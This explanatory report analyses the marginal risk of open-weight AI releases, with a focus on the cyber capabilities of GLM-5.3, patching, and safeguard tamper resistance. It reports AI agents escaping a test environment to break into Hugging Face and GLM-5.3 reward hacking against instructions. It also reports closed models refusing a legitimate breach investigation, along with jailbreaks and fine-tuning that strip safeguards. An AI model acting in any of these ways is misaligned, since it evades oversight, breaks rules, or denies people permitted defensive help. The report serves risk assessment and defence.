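In 2025 IBM gave people on its free plan up to ten minutes of quantum processor time every 28 days and charged $96 a minute, or $5,760 an hour, on its pay-as-you-go plan. Ten minutes is enough for many small exercises, but a serious experiment may need hours of repeated measurements. Universities that can't afford that time have to find a partner or apply for a grant.

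There is little data on who gets machine time. The number of registered users is a poor measure, because someone who ran a single two-qubit circuit counts the same as a company with a reserved machine. Hours used, broken down by country and type of organisation, would be much more informative, and providers could publish them without revealing what anyone ran.

Only wealthy organisations and states can realistically buy a quantum computer. Denmark's state investment fund and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish charity, committed 80 million euros to the company that will own and operate Magne, a planned quantum computer with 50 logical qubits. Denmark will control who uses it but will still depend on American companies for the technology.

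The Open Quantum Institute tries to widen access to quantum computers without requiring each country to buy one. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has hosted the institute since 2024 for a three-year pilot, with funding from the bank UBS. The institute brings together researchers, companies and diplomats to develop uses of quantum computing that serve the United Nations' development goals, such as better food supplies and health. It also helps teams from poorer countries get training and time on machines, which could benefit a good team that has no money. However, companies that donate time can stop, and the teams have no say over which machines the companies build.

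Open Quantum Design also lets its partner organisations help set its direction. A group that built its own machine from the published designs could decide how to use and improve it, but would need far more money and expertise than someone who downloads a language model.

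## How is the added risk of an open release measured?

Spreading the power to use AI also spreads some power to do harm with it. But people can misuse search engines, hacking software and closed models too, so a case of misuse doesn't show that releasing a model made things worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. They define this in words, but it amounts to a subtraction:

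marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm with the tools already available

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose scams cost a country $100 million a year and a new open model would raise that to $103 million. The marginal risk of the release is $3 million a year, even if scammers now use the model to write half of the messages they used to write themselves. Counting every scam that involved the model would greatly overstate the effect of the release.

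*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

### Six steps for one threat

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. One of the threats they work through is the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically:

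1. **Name the threat.** An attacker uses a model to search software for flaws that allow a break-in. The attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state, and their resources differ enormously.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers had automated tools long before language models. Fuzzers, for instance, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
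3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough to get in.
4. **Look for evidence of added harm.** In early 2024 the researchers knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way. Closed models weren't clearly safer, because a request to find flaws looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender.
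5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Defenders were already using language models to improve fuzzers, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders would keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

The six-step assessment found that the marginal risk was low in one case but high for sexualised images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done so, clearly harming the victims.

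The low estimate for software flaws is out of date because the assumptions in the sixth step have become doubtful. In October 2026, after a wave of serious flaws known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view of the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

### What the early studies lacked

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Four studies, on spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. For example, researchers might show that a model could describe a dangerous virus but not check whether a search engine would have turned up the same information.

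This was a fair criticism, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that the added harm is small. Several members of the team also worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. The team acknowledges that its framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen threats.

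Researchers have since run more uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects results from biology. In Anthropic's trials, access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied experts' scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82, and access to Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's threshold of 2. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. These trials are much better evidence than a model's answers alone, but making a working weapon takes far more than a good written protocol. The models were also closed, so the trials don't show how much risk releasing their weights would add.

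OpenAI made a more direct comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, as someone might after downloading it. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so OpenAI concluded that its release would not add substantial danger.

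Such comparisons remain uncommon. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

### Many small steps

OpenAI's reasoning worries critics because the comparison changes with every release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls it "a moving target". Suppose developers may release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 4 percent. Twenty releases at that limit would more than double the risk. A developer whose model would add 8 percent could also stay within the limit by releasing a weaker version first and the full one later. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* makes this argument and adds that the risk also depends on the number of developers. If ten companies each add 1 percent a month, together they add about 10 percent a month.

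The problem is worse for open models because their developers can't withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparing each open release with the previous one as "a slippery slope".

Companies that use such comparisons answer that their own caution achieves little once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found some version of this argument in the safety policies of at least six companies. They say it holds for misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Accidents are different because each model has its own users, so if one model gives dangerous health advice, a second with the same fault harms more people.

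It is better to keep measuring marginal risk but also set a limit on total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests comparing marginal risk with a fixed level of tolerable risk, and notes that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to say whether their baseline is a world without modern AI, such as that of 2023, or the riskiest models already available.

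Suppose the risk was 100 units in 2023, is 140 now, and would be 143 after a new release. A developer could truthfully report an increase of 3 units from the current level or 43 from the 2023 level. If the limit were 150, two further releases that each added 3 units would be acceptable, but a third would not.

A limit on total risk keeps that risk from growing unnoticed, but only if someone can estimate the total. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder than estimating a difference in risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. A limit also puts the whole burden on whoever wants to release the next model, even if other developers caused most of the rise. Nobody can recall the earlier open models, so only better defences could bring the total down.

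AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to restricting models on such uncertain estimates. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and demand confident evidence before restricting them, as they would for other general-purpose technology. It also says that the best models at the time gave attackers "only negligible advantages", which was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now. Waiting for confident evidence works well when a mistake can be reversed, but people may have downloaded an open model hundreds of thousands of times before that evidence is available.

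### How far behind are open models?

Once a closed model can do something dangerous, the capability lag shows roughly how long it will be before anyone can download a model that can do the same. To measure it, researchers give open and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and count the months between their releases. The result depends on the test. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year.

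In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that recent open models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier in cybersecurity. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required a security expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

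The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. In one, the model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at cyberattacks. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek lagged further behind on long attacks. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few and they include no defenders.

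The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately, using a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from many tests by giving every model an ability score θ and every task a difficulty score δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it is 50 percent when the two scores are equal. CAISI chooses the scores that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 91 percent.

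CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, again a lag of four months. Two government institutes reached the same result with different tests, which makes it fairly convincing. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, so the lag may be longer on problems that developers can't train for.

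Capability lag also doesn't measure cost. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

The lag also doesn't show how long any particular attacker has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state or a rich criminal group might steal a closed model's weights, train a copy on its answers or buy access through an intermediary. A small hospital that wants to check its own software probably can't do any of these, so keeping a model closed could delay the hospital more than these attackers. But opportunistic attackers often have no other way to get the model either, and an open release may give them almost all of its benefit at once.

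### Mythos Preview as a head start

Some developers use the lag to give defenders time to prepare. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of partners instead of releasing it publicly, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to gain similar abilities soon and wanted the partners to fix as many flaws as possible first.

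Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May 22. The main difficulty had become confirming each flaw, telling the people responsible for the software, writing and testing a patch, and getting every user to install it. According to a summary by Mostly Serious, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws early on.

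Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable results on some cybersecurity tests, could be downloaded from around the end of August. The head start therefore lasted about 4.8 months, near the short end of AISI's range. Developers would have needed to patch about a hundred flaws a day to fix ten thousand between May 22 and the end of August.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender is protected in time. Let *μ* be one divided by the average number of years a defender takes to get from access to working protection, *λ* the same for an attacker's search for an equivalent model, and *τ* the number of years until the public release. If both times are random and neither gets likelier to end as it goes on, the chance is

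*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)

With *τ* = 0.4 years, the length of the Mythos head start, this gives:

| Average time from access to working protection | Chance of success if attackers must wait for the open model | Chance of success if attackers find another route in a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 92% |
| 3 months | 80% | 69% |
| 6 months | 55% | 47% |
| 12 months | 33% | 28% |

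Five months is therefore plenty for a company that can patch its own servers within weeks, but far too short for hospital equipment or factory controllers that are updated once a year. The formula is too optimistic about devices that are never updated. It is unclear which row applies to most organisations, because nobody has measured how long they take to turn access to such a model into working protection. Commey wants developers to judge a head start by the systems it protects rather than by its length.

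The second column of results is probably more realistic than the first. GPT-5.5, a closed model that anyone could use, beat Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's two cybersecurity tests, though it was clearly weaker at building working attacks. CAISI switched off GPT-5.5's outer safeguards for these tests, whereas an attacker would have had to get around them.

Some evidence suggests that the head start helped. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared companies that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology companies that did not. Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the extra work. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

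That last figure overstates the improvement. The share of flaws exploited fell because defenders found many additional flaws that attackers weren't using, but attackers exploited as many as before. The extra fixes may still have prevented attacks that would have come once a comparable open model was available. Mosk also notes that the restricted release left companies in different countries unequally protected. In addition, a vendor's patch doesn't protect customers until they install it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the company's support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches to users.

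### When the missing ingredient is a machine

Nobody yet has a quantum computer large enough to break today's public-key cryptography, so releasing a programming kit such as Qiskit adds almost nothing to that risk. A better version of Shor's algorithm adds harm by reducing the size of machine needed, which makes the attack possible sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of logical qubits in the best machines doubled every 18 months. A published improvement that cut the qubits needed by 10 percent would make the attack possible 2.7 months earlier. Ten such improvements would cut the requirement by 65 percent and bring the attack forward by 27 months. If the machine's owner would have found the same improvements privately, though, publishing them would add no risk and would give everyone else a reason to replace vulnerable cryptography sooner.

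Defenders' head start in quantum computing therefore lasts until a large enough machine exists, however early the algorithm is published. They can use that time to replace vulnerable cryptography. It may be years rather than months, but no release schedule gives the end date, and a government that built the machine might not announce it. Defenders have less time to protect secrets that must last for decades, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the machine is ready, even if the sender has since switched to post-quantum cryptography.

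## Do open AI models help attackers or defenders more?

The defenders' head start with Claude Mythos Preview ended when Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 online around the end of August 2026. Anyone could then download a model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, whether to protect their own programs or to attack other people's. For now the model probably helps attackers more, mainly because people take much longer to fix a flaw than AI takes to find one. That judgement is uncertain because, although several organisations have tested what GLM-5.3 can do, nobody has counted the real attacks it has enabled or prevented.

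### Can GLM-5.3 write working attacks?

To break into a computer, an attacker needs both a flaw in a program and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain some control over that program. The most powerful exploits let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

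A report published for Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview, found GLM-5.3 nearly as good at producing exploits. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent), against 56 (14 percent) for Mythos Preview, a gap small enough that chance could easily explain it. The report also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. Anthropic is a competitor and wants mandatory tests for such models, so it has an obvious interest in the result. But the exploit count hardly flatters Anthropic, because it shows a freely downloadable model performing about as well as one the company had judged too dangerous for general release.

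In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index compiled by Epoch AI. Because the US government is competing with China, CAISI could be tempted to exaggerate either the American lead or the Chinese threat.

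ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit of known flaws. When CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32 percent and beat GLM-5.2, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Two months later, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61 percent. The best open-weight score appears to have nearly doubled over the summer, though the test settings may have differed somewhat.

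### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench and published the results on October 30. The results are useful because none of the models it tested, several Chinese and one American, comes from a Japanese company. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the test in detail.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model writes an exploit and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the code and checks what it achieved. An exploit that lets the attacker run any code earns the full 16 points. The institute gave each model one attempt per task and up to 300 exchanges with the test software.

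At first GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. When the institute's staff read the logs, they saw that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. Any exploits it had written for those tasks had earned nothing. The staff changed three settings, mostly so that the model could still see its own earlier reasoning, and ran both Chinese models again:

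| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest level of control | Tasks at one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

In seven of its eight best results, GLM-5.3 could run any code. The institute does not know which of the three settings made the difference. The Opus score also comes from the institute's earlier round of tests, so Opus might have scored higher if tested with similar care.

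Three testers with different interests roughly agree on GLM-5.3's score. The new score is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai reported. CAISI's 9.8 is higher, but CAISI let the model try each task three times and kept the best result.

The first score alone could have given false reassurance. A low score is weak evidence that an open-weight model is harmless, because attackers can change the settings, instructions and tools as often as they like. The institute makes this point about its own results.

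A high score doesn't show that a model could take over a computer through Chrome, because the institute ran V8 by itself. Chrome keeps V8 inside a sandbox, a set of barriers that stops a compromised part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer, and an attacker who took over V8 would still have to get through it. The flaws were also public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses or even exploits for some of them during training. The test shows that the model can produce working exploits for known flaws, but it is little evidence of how the model would do with flaws that nobody has found yet.

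### From one exploit to a whole network

After an exploit gets an attacker into one program, stealing a company's data usually takes many more steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, recover from failed approaches and coordinate steps that depended on one another.

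GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. It used its access to one application to reach internal services, moved between machines and wrote its own tools to extract data, which it fixed when they broke. It refused none of the tasks. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

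Models that succeed "at least once" can differ greatly in reliability. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An attacker with thousands of possible targets may accept those odds, because a failure does them little harm and any victim will do. Someone trying to break into one particular bank may not get ten attempts, since the failures could alert its security team. Irregular's result is therefore more worrying for ordinary companies than for well-guarded ones. Irregular is an AI security company, so it benefits when people take such threats seriously, but GLM-5.3 also failed ten of the firm's 13 scenarios.

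Irregular separately added flaws to open-source code and tested how well GLM-5.3 could find them. The model did well, but code memorized in training played a part in about 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find an added flaw by comparing the two versions. That doesn't work for a flaw that has been there since the program was written, because there was never a clean version to memorize. This kind of test therefore probably overstates how well the model would find old flaws in real software. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memorized code.

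The researchers then told GLM-5.3 not to write out remembered code, but it repeatedly did. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected answer by breaking a rule the task depended on. This fault matters more to defenders than to attackers. A hospital that lets an agent check its systems needs it to stay away from the machines keeping patients alive, while a criminal has less to lose if an agent does more damage than intended.

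### Finding flaws for defenders

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it presented evidence that the model could help defenders. The company had run the model on real software and reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The affected projects included operating systems, browser engines and network software, and some of the flaws were about 40 years old. If even a modest share of these flaws are real, the model found problems that human reviewers had missed for decades.

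These figures come from Z.ai itself and cover all the flaws the model found, whether or not anyone fixed them. Automated searches can also produce many useless reports. Noze's blog post *GLM-5.3* gives an example from the paper behind CyberGym, a test on which GLM-5.3 beat some leading American models. The researchers' AI agents crashed programs 759 times, and manual checks confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. If each crash took half an hour to check, the work would take about 380 hours, or 42 hours per confirmed flaw. Software can remove many duplicates first, and newer models may well produce better reports. Z.ai keeps a ledger of the flaws it discloses, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The number of those flaws that maintainers confirm and fix would be a better measure of the benefit than the number found.

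Z.ai presented its release as an alternative to the restricted access that Anthropic had chosen for Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few companies that decide who gets them. This argument is strong for those groups, because most of the world's software comes from people who were never likely to be among Anthropic's partners. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code.

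But a scanning service does not require open weights. Z.ai could have offered OpenVuln to everyone while keeping the weights private, which would have let it watch for customers who scanned other people's software. Open weights do help defenders who can't send their code to an outside company, who don't trust a Chinese company with a list of their weaknesses, or whose work a closed model flags as suspicious.

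### The Hugging Face breach

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but they refused its requests, so it used the open model GLM-5.2. The refusals are understandable, since an attacker might also ask how to move from one machine to the next.

*when guardrails go wrong*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls Hugging Face's response to its breach a clear example of how open models make defence easier. An open model did make defence easier in that case, because Hugging Face could not wait for a supplier to decide whether to trust it and could run the model on its own machines without asking anyone. Hugging Face also has a business hosting open models, but that doesn't make its difficulty any less real.

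Registered access is another way to solve the same problem. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic already let organisations register to use the models most capable of writing exploits. A company that registers before a breach could get help immediately, but many small companies will not think to register in time.

The investigation also needed only GLM-5.2, which never reached the highest level in the Japanese test. Reading logs and explaining malicious code seems to take less offensive skill than writing an exploit for a browser. The case is therefore good evidence for having a capable open model available in an emergency, but much weaker evidence for releasing each stronger model.

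The breach is also awkward for supporters of closed models, because the agents that broke in came from OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed. But OpenAI could stop those agents once it knew what they were doing.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

Criminals took an interest in open models before GLM-5.3 existed. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Forum talk shows interest, but people on such forums also boast, and Axios did not connect the discussions to any particular attack.

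In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that a privately run model might matter to criminals even if it is not the best at writing exploits, because no single task holds up most criminal hacking. An agent that can help with the whole process, from breaking in to staying hidden and spreading through the network, could let one person run several attacks at once. Attackers have already done some of this with closed models, as Anthropic has reported. If they run the model themselves, no provider can detect them and close their accounts.

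On October 6, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 became available, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. That was a fair answer to predictions of immediate disaster, but attacks could take longer to come to light, because criminals need time to build tools around a new model and companies often discover a break-in long after it happened.

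Public reports also tend to miss attacks that use open models. If someone misuses Claude, Anthropic may see the conversations and publish what it found. But an attacker can run GLM-5.3 on a private machine, and the victim then sees only the attack, which may look the same whichever model helped write it. Closed models could therefore dominate the public record even if criminals used open ones more. There are exceptions, such as the reports Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines.

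The evidence became stronger on November 24, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider them novel, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

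The centre's warning links open models to real attacks. Seven weeks earlier, Lambert had found no public case of an attack using GLM-5.3. The warning gives no way to tell how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resold access, which matters for judging the release. If attackers can easily switch to resold accounts, they would have carried out many of the same attacks without open weights, and the added harm is smaller. But a provider can close a resold account in the middle of an attack and may keep a record of it. Open models probably made some of these attacks cheaper or safer to carry out, but nobody outside the investigations can say how many.

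On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). "AI-enabled" covers open models, closed models, stolen accounts and specialised hacking tools, so the warning is evidence of a growing threat from AI in general. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, an open model, but better closed models came out in the same months.

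Figures from Japan raise the same difficulty. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly an eightfold rise in the daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But one break-in at a software supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less. Investigators could make all of these figures more useful by recording which model an attacker used, when they can tell, and how the attacker got access to it.

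### How fast do people patch?

A software patch reveals something about the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then write an exploit that works against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Defenders have long relied on this work taking time, even for skilled people.

The Japanese test suggests how little time it may take now. GLM-5.3 worked through the 41 known flaws in about 74 hours, or less than two hours each, at an estimated cost of $679. It produced seven exploits that could run any code, at an average cost of $97 with failures included. Because the flaws were already public, the test resembles an attack on people who are slow to patch more than a search for new flaws.

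Suppose attackers need *d* days after a patch is released to write an exploit, and organisations of a certain kind take *m* days on average to install the patch. If each organisation that has not yet installed it has the same chance of doing so every day, the share still exposed when the exploit appears is e^(−*d*/*m*).

| Average time to install a patch | Still exposed if attackers need 14 days | Still exposed if attackers need 1 day |
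|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.1% | 61% |
| 30 days | 63% | 97% |
| 180 days | 93% | 99% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

The biggest change is for organisations that patch within days, which used to be almost completely safe from this kind of attack. They stay exposed for only another two days on average, though, compared with another month for those in the second row. These numbers are illustrative, and not every exposed organisation will be attacked. But if AI makes exploits this quick to write, a company can't protect itself just by patching faster than most others. It needs patches that install automatically, and other defences until they are installed.

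Tests of open models can also help defenders decide which patches are most urgent. Security teams usually have far more patches than they have time to install, so they rank them by the technical severity of the flaw or by whether anyone has used it in an attack. Japan's institute proposes also considering whether a model that attackers can download has already managed to exploit the flaw. Nobody has tested whether this would lead to better decisions. The approach would be harder to use with closed models because the developer may change or withdraw them at any time, whereas a defender can run the same GLM-5.3 that an attacker has.

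### Who can afford to scan?

In the long run, cheap models could favour defenders, because a given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program. If maintainers find and fix those flaws first, an attacker with the same model has fewer to exploit.

Suppose a program has ten such flaws and a scan has a 30 percent chance of finding each flaw. An attacker who scans the program once has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. If the maintainers have already scanned it five times and fixed everything they found, the attacker's chance drops to 40 percent. After ten scans by the maintainers, it is 8 percent. Z.ai reported an average of nine flaws per project, so ten is plausible, but the 30 percent is a guess.

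The same reasoning also shows a risk, because the maintainers have to pay for ten scans and the attacker for only one. Prices therefore matter more to defenders. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 needed more tokens than Claude Opus 4.8 to reach the first level of an exploit, but cost about half as much ($3.70 against $7.26). Cheap open models like this help defenders, especially with software that has no rich company behind it, such as the many small open-source libraries that other programs depend on.

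The maintainers also have to fix the flaws they find, which was the slow part of Project Glasswing even with large companies helping. A volunteer who has 2,000 new reports and two free evenings a week can fix few of them, so the reports hardly make the software safer. A developer that releases a strong model could help defenders more by paying people to fix flaws than by finding another thousand.

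Each new model can also find flaws that its predecessor missed, so defenders have to scan their code again. Attackers can start scanning on the same day unless defenders have a head start. Well-funded defenders still have an advantage because they can use the stronger closed models. Small defenders mostly have the same tools as attackers, and some attackers get better ones by buying resold access to closed models.

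### Systems that nobody updates

Many devices rarely get patches. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist, Gallagher, who expects cheap offensive AI to do the most damage to industrial controls, old security cameras, door-access panels, and building heating and cooling systems. Companies watch their office computers fairly closely, but they often don't know how many of these devices they have. Some manufacturers have gone out of business. Others still issue patches, but a factory may have to stop production to install them.

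A model that finds flaws is of limited use to owners who can't patch their devices. A water company might use one to discover a serious flaw in its pump controllers, but if it can't patch them, an attacker with the same model gains much more from finding the flaw.

The owners can still protect these devices without patching them, by disconnecting them from the internet, allowing connections only from a few known computers, or replacing the worst ones. These steps are standard advice for this kind of equipment, and may be among those the National Cyber Security Centre had in mind when it said good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Most require no AI, but somebody has to find every device and pay for the work, and a small water company may have neither the staff nor the money.

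## Can an open model be released with safeguards that last?

Since many owners of vulnerable systems can't protect themselves in time, developers could try to publish models that are hard to misuse. The usual safeguards don't last, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and account bans, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Some models' refusals are easy to get past even before anyone changes the weights. In tests for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude, probably in part because Anthropic can also screen requests on its own servers.

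Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard. Most safeguards that developers add to a finished model fail within a few hundred training steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The likely reason is that teaching a model to refuse doesn't remove what it knows, so further training only has to undo the refusal.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

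In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep potentially dangerous knowledge of biology out of the model from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in whether that text included documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for a list of technical terms. Documents with at least two went to a small classifier model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which determined whether they were removed. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase.

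The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while random guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

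The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also did not regain the knowledge when fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the safeguards from a rival method called circuit breaking. This matters because many users fine-tune a model for innocent reasons and don't want to weaken its safeguards by accident.

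Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, it answered well. A model with a search tool could find such text itself, although a person could use the same tool without the model. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's handling of harmful material, helped with this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood both supplied documents and hostile fine-tuning.

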